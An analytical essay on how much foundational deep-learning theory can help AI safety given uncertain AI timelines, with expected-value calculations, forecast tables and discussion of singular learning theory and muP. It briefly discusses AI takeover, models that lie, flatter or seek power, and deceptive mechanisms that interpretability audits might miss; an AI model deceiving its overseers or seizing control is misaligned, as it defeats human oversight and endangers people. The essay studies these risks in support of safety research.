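# The value of foundational deep learning science for AI safety under short and long timelines

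## Foundational deep learning science and AI timelines

Deep learning is the method behind almost all prominent AI systems of the 2020s. Engineers build a neural network, a mathematical function with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. An algorithm then changes the parameters step by step until the network's outputs fit the training data. Engineers found most of the training recipes by trial and error, and nobody has a general explanation of why the method works so well.

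Foundational deep learning science is research that seeks general, predictive explanations of how neural networks learn and generalise, without aiming at an immediate product or safety fix. Researchers study why such a simple training procedure finds good solutions, what a network has learned by the end of training, and how it generalises to inputs unlike those it was trained on. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, think people need these answers before they can trust very capable systems. Progress on these questions is slow and such systems may arrive soon, so the value of the science for safety depends partly on when each arrives.

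Most safety work is more applied than foundational deep learning science. A developer who notices that a model flatters its users can change the training data, and an evaluation team can test a new model for dangerous skills before release, without a theory of training. The area of safety work closest to the foundational science is mechanistic interpretability, which studies trained networks. Researchers look for "features", internal signals that stand for something such as a person or a programming concept, and for the "circuits" that combine them. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare interpretability to biology and their own theoretical work to physics. They describe a further level of study, the "psychology" of models, which covers their capabilities, personality and goals. Interpretability researchers often assume that a feature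 corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, or that only a few features are active on any one input. A theory of training could show when those assumptions hold.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to try to do what people want. By 2022, alignment researchers were circulating project lists under the name "science of deep learning". The approach was to pick an odd phenomenon, such as grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to handle new ones. Researchers would then find out when it occurs, look inside the network, and state a hypothesis precisely enough that two people could agree on an experiment to test it. One proposed measure of progress was whether anyone could use only a network's size, settings, data and compute to predict, before training, whether it would learn a particular skill. Proponents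 already conceded that such knowledge could also make AI more capable.

### Learning mechanics and singular learning theory

Learning mechanics is the name Simon and colleagues give to an emerging mathematical theory of training that predicts coarse, average quantities. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is on its way:

1. Some simplified networks have exactly solvable training dynamics, and the solutions show them learning the strongest patterns in the data first.
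2. Letting a network's width go to infinity simplifies the mathematics and reveals two regimes, a "lazy" one in which its internal representations barely move and a "rich" one in which it learns new features.
3. A model's test loss, its average error on fresh data, falls along a simple power law as compute, data and network size grow.
4. Theory now explains how to scale some hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose by hand, so that engineers can tune a small model and carry the values over to a large one.
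5. Networks with different designs, and even networks trained on images and on text, tend to arrive at similar internal representations, though how similar they look depends on the measure.

One small result in this field concerns gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, in which each step moves the parameters downhill on the loss by an amount proportional to a learning rate η. On a simple bowl-shaped loss with curvature *a*, one step multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − η*a*), so the steps overshoot by more and more once *a* exceeds 2/η. In experiments that train real networks on their full dataset at each step, the sharpest curvature rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Theorists can explain why it stays there, since overshooting makes the parameters oscillate, which pushes them towards flatter regions of the loss. They cannot yet explain why the curvature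 rises to that level in realistic networks.

That is predictive science, but it is far from predicting whether a chatbot will deceive someone. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this, placing learning mechanics farthest from model psychology. They argue briefly that it could aid safety because regulators need clear descriptions of what they regulate and interpretability needs firmer foundations. Most of the safety value they describe would therefore come through other fields.

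Singular learning theory makes more direct contact with safety. It is a Bayesian theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe over more than two decades, that links what a network learns to the geometry of its loss landscape (the loss pictured as terrain over all possible parameter settings). Rather than following one network through training, it asks how probable each region of that terrain is after *n* training examples. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by researchers at the research group Timaeus and several universities, draw a safety argument from one of its results. To a good approximation, the Bayesian cost of a region is

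loss × *n* + λ × log *n*

and a lower cost means a higher probability. Here λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how complex the solution is. Broad, flat basins have a low λ.

Suppose the developers intended a complex solution that fits the data slightly better than a simpler shortcut. The loss term grows in proportion to *n* and the complexity term only with log *n*, so the intended solution eventually becomes more probable. The shortcut is more probable as long as *n*/log *n* is below the gap in λ divided by the gap in loss. With invented gaps of 50 in λ and 0.01 in loss, the shortcut remains more probable until about 54,500 examples. So even when the data perfectly specify the right behaviour, a different solution can be more probable.

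This theorem concerns Bayesian probabilities, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which need not find the most probable parameters, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge. Their best evidence that the theorem carries over to gradient descent is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers (the usual architecture of language models) learning a toy regression task. Training first approached the simpler solution and then moved to the more complex one, much as the theory would suggest. The simpler solution generalised, while the complex one memorised the data, so simplicity is not bad in itself. The theory offers safety researchers a way to ask which solution training will favour, but so far it has yielded answers only in small cases.

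### The safety case, step by step

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues begin their argument with how developers align models. Developers fine-tune a model on example conversations, use human ratings to train it towards the answers people prefer, or train it against a written set of principles. All of these methods shape the model's behaviour indirectly, by changing the data it learns from.

Training data and procedure determine what a network learns, and what it learns determines how it behaves in new situations, but nobody can predict either step well. Many different parameter settings fit the same data about equally well, and they can do so by different internal methods. Two networks with the same test score can behave differently when the inputs change. Tests sample only the situations that testers thought of, and a capable system in wide use will encounter others. Passing tests is therefore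 weak evidence that the system will behave well in use, and that evidence gets weaker as conditions move further from those of training.

Researchers have shown that current safety fine-tuning is easy to undo, which suggests that the changes it makes are shallow. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a science that lets people read a network's internal structure and, eventually, choose training data to produce the structure they want. Reinforcement learning makes both tasks harder because an agent's own actions help produce the data it learns from.

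Both links do seem poorly understood, but it is less clear that safety *requires* a deep theory of them. Developers turned next-word predictors into usable assistants without one, using techniques that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call surprisingly effective. They respond with a comparison to early steam engines, which were built by tinkerers. Accidents followed as pressures and temperatures rose, and engineers then needed thermodynamics to run the machines safely. The comparison is fair, but engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before thermodynamics existed, and they could learn from the explosions in the meantime. It is uncertain whether AI developers will have a comparable period in which to learn.

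### Timelines and deadlines

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability. It is best stated as a probability distribution (say, 20% by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2031) because a single year doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. The deadline is the last date when a scientific result can still affect how developers build the decisive AI systems, the ones whose behaviour determines whether things go well. It normally comes before those systems exist, since developers must choose a design and a training plan first.

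The maturity date is when a line of research becomes good enough to use for safety. Time to payoff is the time from doing a piece of research to its first real use in making AI systems safer. A single result may find a use while the theory around it still has many gaps. Simon and colleagues expect that researchers could solve their ten open problems within about a decade. If the deadline is 2029, a theory that matures in 2036 will be too late as a whole, though parts of it might be ready in time.

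Some of the time to payoff is serial time, which is calendar time that the research needs no matter how many people work on it. An effort's leverage in a particular timeline is the good it does if that timeline turns out to be true, regardless of how probable the timeline is.

The deadline depends on which milestone is meant. An automated researcher is an AI system that carries out research projects with little or no human help. It needs the skills of only one profession, so it could well arrive before artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Superintelligence requires more than AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

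Someone who expects automated researchers to design their own successors without human direction should set the research deadline at or before the arrival of those researchers. Someone who expects people to keep directing them can set it later, and may also see value in seeding, which is doing partial research now that automated researchers can be directed to continue. An AGI date helps with neither calculation unless the forecaster says what the system can do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), adds other candidate milestones, including a "point of no return" after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. This resembles a research deadline, but developers would need a theory some time before that point for it to help.

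### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts shortened abruptly in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The Indian Express reports OpenAI's target for an AI researcher in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), and Inc. Russia (2026) reports a new estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The longest timelines here come from a survey of published AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, which the Hungarian news site Portfolio describes in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

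| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
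| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher, as above | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Would be surprised to see nothing close by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down |
| OpenAI, in The Indian Express | AI researcher able to advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 | A company target, with no probability attached |
| Legg, in Inc. Russia | AGI, with no definition reported | 65% by 2028, up from 50% | None reported |
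| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 | Answers from December 2024 |
| AI Impacts survey, in Portfolio | All occupations can be automated | 50% by 2098 | Same survey, different question |

The answers in the last two rows are 56 years apart, even though they come from one survey and the milestones sound nearly alike, so the exact definition of a milestone matters. The survey is also old for this subject, had a 10% response rate, and probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies.

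The short forecasts rely heavily on one document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

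In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam disputes the forecasts, arguing that AI systems reach 80% success only on real tasks of around 9 minutes at Google and, after his adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. This is a good reason to doubt extrapolations from tidy benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence about dates, because a fast enough trend closes even a large gap within a few years, though Naam also disputes how fast the trend is on real work. The recent track record favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, the general public and AI experts had all expected too little, while those who had expected slightly too much were mostly company leaders.

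Still, forecasters keep revising their timelines. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a model that put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that by April Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November Lifland moved his median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz advises distrusting any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later.

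## Calculating the value of slow research when the deadline is uncertain

Foundational deep learning science could arrive too late on one timeline and in good time on another, so anyone who judges it by a single date, such as 2027, may miss most of its value. A planner who is unsure of the deadline can take each possible deadline in turn, estimate what the research would achieve if that deadline were the real one, and weight the answer by its probability. The sum is the expected value of the research:

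value = sum over timelines of (probability of the timeline) × (chance the science matures in time) × (risk reduction if it does) × (value of the future saved)

The chance of maturing in time is the probability that the science matures before the deadline and still applies to the systems developers are building by then. Risk reduction is how much the probability of a catastrophe, such as AI systems taking control from people, falls once developers can use the science. The value of the future saved is how well things would go if people avoided that catastrophe.

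The leverage of the research on a given timeline is the product of the last three factors. Leverage is different from probability, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone can think 2045 is the most likely deadline and still prepare for 2027, because an hour of their work would do far more good if the deadline were 2027. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), notes that people have given far more attention to which timelines are likely than to where they can have more impact.

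### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the deadline is the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and the science has a 1%, 25% or 60% chance, respectively, of maturing by then. Suppose also that the risk reduction and the value of the future are the same on every timeline, so they don't affect the comparison. One planner has short timelines and another has long ones.

| Deadline | Chance of maturing in time | Short-timeline weight | Contribution | Long-timeline weight | Contribution |
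|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1% | 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 2035 | 25% | 0.3 | 7.5% | 0.4 | 10% |
| 2045 | 60% | 0.1 | 6% | 0.5 | 30% |
| Total | | | 14.1% | | 40.1% |

Each total is the overall chance that the science matures in time. The total for the planner with long timelines is nearly three times as high, though the debate about timelines might suggest a larger gap. About 96% of the short-timeline total (13.5 of the 14.1 points) comes from 2035 and 2045. A planner with short timelines who supports this research therefore does so almost entirely for its value in scenarios they consider less likely.

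This also shows which inputs matter. Doubling the chance of maturing by 2027, from 1% to 2%, adds only 0.6 points to the short-timeline total, while raising the 2035 chance from 25% to 30% adds 1.5. Great confidence in an early deadline does sink the research: weights of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01 give a total of about 2.5%. (The 1% also leaves out seeding, which could give unfinished work some value on the earliest timeline.)

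Planning for a single date can make slow research look far less valuable than it is. Delaney suggests that people should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of their timelines, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. For the short-timeline planner in the example, that date is the end of 2027. The science has a 1% chance of being ready by then, so the planner would ignore nearly all of its value. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines.

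The example uses three dates, but the same calculation works for a continuous range. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* presents a model for funders that multiplies the probability that AGI arrives at time *t* by the probability of success if it arrives then, and integrates over *t*. The probability of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness, which combines research with influence over AI developers. Extra preparation therefore raises that probability a little at first, then a lot, then a little again.

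The S-shape matters for a theory that may be of little use until much of it is in place. Under the model, funders who expect AGI soon should only occasionally save their money for later. One such case is when the chance of success is low today but would rise steeply with an amount of preparation that people could complete in a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence over AI developers must either stay fairly cheap or matter little. Foundational science might have a low chance of success now and steep gains later, but nobody has measured where it sits on the curve.

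### What extra work adds

The calculation so far is for the value of the science as a whole. A funder usually faces a narrower decision, such as whether to pay for ten more researchers. Most of the science may get done without them, so they mainly help it get done sooner.

Call the deadline *D* and the maturity date *X*, and suppose that extra work brings *X* forward by *d* years. If *D* is later than *X*, the science would have been ready anyway. If *D* is earlier than *X* − *d*, the science is too late even with the extra work. The extra work changes the outcome only if the deadline falls between *X* − *d* and *X*, so

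gain in the chance of being in time ≈ *d* × (probability density of the deadline at *X*)

The density is the probability per year that the deadline falls around that date. The full value of the extra work is the gain multiplied by the risk reduction and the value of the future, as before.

Suppose the science would mature in 2040 and extra work saves one year. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 2030 to 2050, there is a 1/20 chance that it falls in the year saved, so the extra work raises the chance that the science matures in time by 5 percentage points. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 2027 to 2035, the gain is zero, because the science would be too late in either 2039 or 2040. The gain is also zero if the deadline falls between 2060 and 2100, because the science would be ready decades early even without the extra work. Longer timelines raise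 the chance that foundational research matures in time, but when they are very long, extra work now can be worth little.

The exact zeros result from treating *X* as known, which it isn't. If the maturity date is equally likely to fall anywhere from 2030 to 2050, accelerating the science by a year gains roughly 3 points even with a deadline between 2027 and 2035, because the science might be nearly ready when the deadline comes. In general, extra work is worth most when the plausible maturity dates overlap with the plausible deadlines.

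tsvibt (2022), in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, ran a similar calculation for a different slow plan, in which a group of people with enhanced abilities would work on alignment. On the blogger's own timelines, finishing the plan in 10 years rather than 15 cuts the chance of ruin by 1.8 percentage points. With less aggressive timelines, in which AGI always has a 3% chance of arriving in the next year, the same five years are worth 3.1 points. So the longer timelines raise the value of speed in this case, as they should when the plan would otherwise often finish too late.

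The simple formula would give a much larger gain of about 10%, which is the chance that AGI arrives between year 10 and year 15 at 3% a year. tsvibt's figure is lower because the enhanced group still has to solve alignment after the plan is finished, which in the model can take decades. A mature theory of deep learning would also take time to become useful, since developers would have to turn it into methods and adopt them. tsvibt adds that the figures should be lowered further to account for the chance that the group fails altogether or that AGI would not have led to ruin.

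A toy funding model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives a similar result for long timelines. If the median timeline is 100 years, the best plan is to spend nothing for the first 50 years and around 1% of the available money a year after that. If the median is 10 years, the best plan is to spend 5% a year for the first decade. Unspent money earns returns, but research skills and half-finished theories may not hold their value as well, so the model is only weak evidence that researchers should wait.

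The marginal formula also assumes that the science will mature eventually and that extra work only makes it mature sooner, which is wrong for some projects. If a line of research would stop without one small group, supporting that group adds the whole chance that the research matures in time, which could be many times the value of speeding it up by a year. A funder therefore needs to know how likely somebody else is to do the same work.

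### How leverage varies with the timeline

The worked example assumed that saving the future is worth the same on every timeline. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill try to improve on that assumption in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note published by Forethought in January 2026. They compare worlds in which AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They set aside how likely each world is and ask where people can do the most good.

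Taylor and MacAskill separate two kinds of impact. *Takeover impact* is the reduction in the probability of an AI takeover, multiplied by the value the future would have without one. *Trajectory impact* is the improvement in the value of a future without a takeover, multiplied by the probability of avoiding a takeover. Work to prevent AI-assisted coups, for example, aims at trajectory impact. Foundational deep learning science, when people pursue it for alignment, aims mostly at takeover impact.

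The usual argument for focusing on short timelines is that few people are preparing for them and that the risk of AI takeover is higher, so there is more risk to reduce. Taylor and MacAskill accept both points and add that people in AI safety currently have close links to the leading companies, but would probably lose them if governments took over AI projects or the lead moved to China.

However, longer timelines give people time to build up money, knowledge and staff. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the funding and staff for this kind of work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, according to the note. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. Taylor and MacAskill also expect AI capabilities to rise more slowly after automation on longer timelines, which would give institutions more warning and more chance to use AI labour on the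 problems. But governments and others would by then be doing more about takeover risk, so each extra contribution would matter less.

They suggest that current AI systems might be unusually safe because learning from human text gives them a good understanding of human values. On a long timeline, developers may have moved to another method. That could increase the risk, leaving more for a theory to reduce, but it could also make a theory of today's networks less relevant. A general theory of training should stay more relevant after such a change than a detailed account of one kind of model.

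Their advice depends on what a person has to offer:

- **Direct work against takeover** probably has the most leverage if automation comes in the earlier part of a range of two to ten years. This applies to researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start at once.
- **Funding against takeover** probably has the most leverage towards the later end of that range, closer to 2035. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well by 2027, whereas a slower transition might let funders pay for large numbers of controlled AI researchers.
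- **Work on the trajectory** probably has the most leverage on timelines of ten years or more, because the chance of avoiding takeover is higher there.

Each of them compared the value of the future across timelines by estimating four probabilities and multiplying them. These were the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all resources), avoiding other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of moral reflection or bargaining.

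| | Value in 2027 | Value in 2035 | Value in 2045 | 2035 relative to 2027 | 2035 relative to 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.29 | 1.93 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 1.54 | 1.58 |

Both think a future saved on a 2035 timeline is worth the most. They value 2027 less mainly because a handful of people would be more likely to seize power, and 2045 less mainly because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, would have more influence. Their absolute estimates for 2027 differ about fivefold, largely because MacAskill is much less optimistic that people with good enough values will hold power.

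These numbers deserve little weight individually, as Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge, describing some inputs as "illegible guesses". They had expected longer timelines to have better futures but changed their minds during the exercise, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 highest. The arithmetic also seems to contain an error, since Taylor's listed inputs for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, which would make her last ratio about 1.75 instead of 1.93. Taylor and MacAskill think the numbers matter less than the conceptual point that planners should count the value of the future as well as the reduction in risk.

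This factor is minor for slow research, because the value of the future varies by less than a factor of two between dates, while the chance of the research maturing in time varies by a factor of 60. If a future saved in 2027 counts as one unit, applying Taylor's and MacAskill's published values to the invented example changes the short-timeline total from 14.1 to 14.2 and 18.1, respectively, and the long-timeline total from 40.1 to 33.0 and 44.9.

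For the same reason, the advice about direct work does not carry over to foundational science. Taylor and MacAskill say someone should aim at 2027 over 2035 if they can reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's numbers, or 54% more on MacAskill's. A researcher who can contribute immediately might manage that. But in the invented example, the science is 25 times less likely to be ready for 2027 than for 2035, so it would have to reduce risk more than 30 times as much, once ready, to meet either threshold. A researcher who is free to switch to faster, more applied work can still have the most leverage under short timelines.

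Risk reduction is the hardest factor to find estimates for. Delaney points out that it depends on how dangerous someone thinks AI is overall. If the danger is fairly low, most catastrophes probably happen on unusually short timelines, so there is more to prevent on those timelines. If the danger is very high, most worlds with any real chance of survival may have long timelines, and a small effort might matter more in them. Two people who expect the same timelines could therefore value foundational science very differently.

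### When to do the work

An older version of the question is when to use a fixed amount of labour. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He begins with a reason for delay that he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the less people know about its form and how best to deal with it. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of one type of AI may find that the important systems are of another type, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

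Ord then gives four reasons to do some kinds of work early. Correcting a field's direction helps more the sooner it happens. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them early. Work that attracts money or people can grow, and he thinks an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later labour. Finally, some research has serial depth, meaning researchers must complete its stages in order. Ord is least certain about the last reason, since the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of only a couple of years.

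He concludes that early effort should go mainly to direction, skills and growth, with most research on specific risks coming later. He thinks it quite plausible that research on specific risks has less than a tenth of the expected value if done early rather than later, and that early work on growth or direction has ten times as much value. These are order-of-magnitude guesses. He also allows that some early research is worthwhile because it shows whether a risk is credible, helps people choose a direction, or makes a subject respectable enough for academics to work on.

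In 2014 this would have been a good argument against most early technical work. Ord relied on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away, and transformers had not yet been invented. Researchers can now study systems that may closely resemble the decisive ones, particularly if the deadline is near. Nearsightedness is still a serious problem for the 2045 timeline, although foundational science partly avoids it by being general. Such research can also help researchers decide what to work on, if it shows which safety methods rest on false assumptions.

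Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that uncertainty about the deadline favours more direct research early on. Only people working today can help if AI comes soon, whereas many others will have time to help if it comes late. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this by assuming that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total resources spent on it. The effect of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total resources the problem will receive before the deadline.

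He compared work for AI arriving within 20 years with work for AI arriving 20 to 70 years away:

value of soon-work ÷ value of later-work = (ratio of probabilities) × (ratio of relevance) × (later resources ÷ soon resources)

Relevance corrects for nearsightedness. The median estimates from researchers at the institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to make work on early scenarios about 3.3 times as valuable as work on later ones. A second model assumed that work today attracts more work later, so that both fields keep growing exponentially. In that model, work on the later problem was about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models and took them as weak support for giving early scenarios more attention.

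The inputs were rough enough that the answer could reverse. Estimates of the resource ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4, with the other medians unchanged, later-work comes out ahead even in the first model. A more basic problem for slow research is that the model counts all work done before the deadline as useful, as though only the total mattered. A theory that needs ten years is no more valuable for being neglected on a three-year timeline, because its first successes would come too late. Cotton-Barratt's argument therefore favours early scenarios only for work that can pay off in them.

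In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of either short or long timelines. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. A reader of the essay's Effective Altruism Forum version objected that such milestones are vague. Ord answered that he wants to know when people must have solved alignment or paused AI development, and that a more measurable milestone would need a second forecast to connect it to that date. His median is therefore close to a deadline in the sense used here. He gave the same median in a later interview with Wiblin.

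*Broad Timelines* lists foundational research among the kinds of work that can have large benefits after several years. Ord's main example is a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts a 1 in 5 chance on transformative AI arriving first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an impact, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for timelines.

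The 80% depends heavily on whose forecast you use. The short-timeline planner in the invented example puts a 60% chance on a deadline in 2027, so a five-year project started now would keep only 40% of its value. Books also have fairly predictable schedules, but a scientific theory may take twice as long as its proponents expect or never work at all. Ord's calculation is a good reply to people who dismiss every five-year project, but it can't establish that a particular theory is worth funding.

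Another commenter on the same version agreed that the range of plausible timelines is broad but still thought most people should focus on short ones. This commenter gave a 25% chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives sooner. That seems right for much safety work. Researchers would probably still learn something in 2035 from a method for catching deception in current models, but a theory that is only a third finished in 2027 may not help them then.

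Delaney also argues that planning for short timelines first has option value, because switching to longer-timeline plans if AI progress slows is easier than switching the other way. He makes an exception for work that needs serial time, because nobody can rush it at the end. Putting off foundational science for a year could delay its maturity by up to a year. If the work would otherwise mature in 2040, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 2030 to 2050, then by the marginal formula this delay would reduce the chance that the work matures in time by up to 5 percentage points. The delay would make no difference if the deadline were certain to come by 2035.

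## How long foundational work takes to help safety

The invented example gave foundational science a 25% chance of maturing by 2035. That figure is hard to replace with a real estimate, because researchers who give dates are predicting different results, which could arrive decades apart. Some mean a full theory of large models, which would explain how a system such as a chatbot came to behave as it does. Others mean a partial theory that solves one engineering problem, or firmer foundations for interpretability, so that people can trust what they find inside a network.

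### What the estimates are estimates of

Simon and colleagues give no date for a full theory. They expect that building up to large language models will be hard and take "considerable time", and they note that major sciences have usually needed at least several decades. They mean this to reassure readers who wonder why decades of work haven't produced a theory, but it is discouraging for anyone with a deadline. Counting from around 2012, when deep learning began to beat other methods in practice, three decades would end around 2042.

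Their forecast that researchers could solve ten open problems by about 2036 covers much less than a full theory, and some of the ten would do little for safety. Explaining why one optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) works better than another would mainly make training cheaper. Two other problems seem more relevant to safety. One is to define "feature" formally. The other is to find out whether networks tend to learn the simplest function that fits their data, and by what measure of simplicity. The answer bears on whether training will produce a shortcut instead of the behaviour developers intended. They don't predict which problems will be solved first, and they work on these problems themselves.

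In the near term, Simon and colleagues hope for "local theories", which explain only one part of deep learning. Their examples are scaling laws, rules for setting hyperparameters, better optimisers, and methods that trace a model's output to the training examples that influenced it. Only the last has an obvious safety use, since it could help a developer find the data that caused a model to misbehave.

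The best-known forecast for interpretability comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He bet strongly that researchers would have a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). This checkup would very probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He also feared that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. At the time, its researchers had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

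Researchers might build such a checkup without a theory of training, but they could use one to test assumptions behind it, such as locality, the idea that a feature or circuit sits in a particular part of the network. If deceptive mechanisms are usually spread across the whole network, an auditor who searches a few components for one and finds nothing has learned little. Simon and colleagues include this check in the problem of defining features, so their date for it also falls within the decade.

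The shortest estimates come from Timaeus, a research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. In early 2025, it aimed to demonstrate concrete safety improvements in the most capable current models within 6 to 12 months. It expected new techniques for finding circuits that year, and better ways of aligning models after two years or more.

| Source | Date | What it is a date for | Kind of statement |
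|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | At least several decades | The development of a major science | Historical generalisation |
| Simon and colleagues | By about 2036 | Solutions to ten open problems | Forecast by proponents |
| Amodei | 2030–2035 | Reliable diagnosis of problems in very advanced AI | Personal bet, made in April 2025 |
| Amodei | 2027 | Reliable detection of most model problems | Company goal |
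| Timaeus | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Concrete safety improvements in frontier models | Group's goal |
| Timaeus | 2027 or later | More principled alignment techniques | Group's expectation |

If the deadline is the end of 2027, a planner can count only on the goals here that organisations set for themselves. A 2035 deadline would leave time for Amodei's checkup and perhaps for most of the ten problems. Only the 2045 deadline leaves much chance of a full theory.

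### Maximal update parameterisation

The clearest practical success of deep learning theory is a rule for setting the learning rate, the size of each training step. The best rate normally changes with the network's width (the number of units in each layer), so a rate that works on a small model can fail on a large one. Developers can't afford to train a very large model dozens of times to find the best rate.

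A simplified calculation shows why the learning rate must depend on a layer's width. Each unit in a layer adds up *n* weighted inputs, where *n* is the width. The initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel, but a training step changes all the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient, so one step changes the unit's total by an amount proportional to η × *n*. In a layer 32 times as wide, the same learning rate has 32 times the effect. To keep the effect constant, engineers must divide the learning rate by the width.

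The general rule is

learning rate = η₀ × width^*c*

where η₀ is a base rate that doesn't depend on width, and *c* is −1 in the case just described. The right exponent differs between types of layer and between optimisers. Yang and Hu worked out in 2021 which exponents give sensible training as the width goes to infinity. As Simon and colleagues explain, some choices make training blow up and others make it do nothing. Every remaining choice leads to either the lazy regime or the rich one. Most tasks require a network to learn features, so engineers should choose the exponents that give the rich regime. Those exponents make up maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

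In 2022, Yang and colleagues trained transformers of different widths on a text dataset. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as the models got wider. With maximal update parametrization (μP), which scales each layer's initialization and learning rate according to its width, the best base learning rate hardly changed. An engineer can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings on a wider one.

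Suppose the best rate for a model of width 256 is 0.004. For a model of width 8,192, which is 32 times as wide, the rule with *c* = −1 gives 0.000125. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, and so does the computing it needs for each word of training text. A trial on the small model would therefore cost about 1/1,024 as much as a trial on the large one with the same data. A hundred small trials would cost about a tenth of one full-sized run. (These numbers are invented, and the real saving depends on how much tuning a developer would otherwise have done.)

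The 2022 demonstration came only a year after the 2021 analysis, partly because the rule is very easy to test. Developers can train a few models and see whether the loss goes down. No comparable test exists for a claim that a model won't deceive its users. Developers could also use the theory before it was complete. It describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it still doesn't fully account for how well the rule works at the widths developers use. Researchers have since extended the approach from width to depth.

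It is doubtful that μP has helped safety. Its direct effect is to make large models cheaper to tune, or better for the same money. Simon and colleagues list hyperparameter transfer among the practical reasons for a theory, while their safety reasons all concern what a theory might do later. μP may help safety indirectly, because if small and large networks train in the same regime, safety researchers have somewhat more reason to expect findings from small models to hold for large ones, though a shared learning rate is weak evidence that two models have similar goals.

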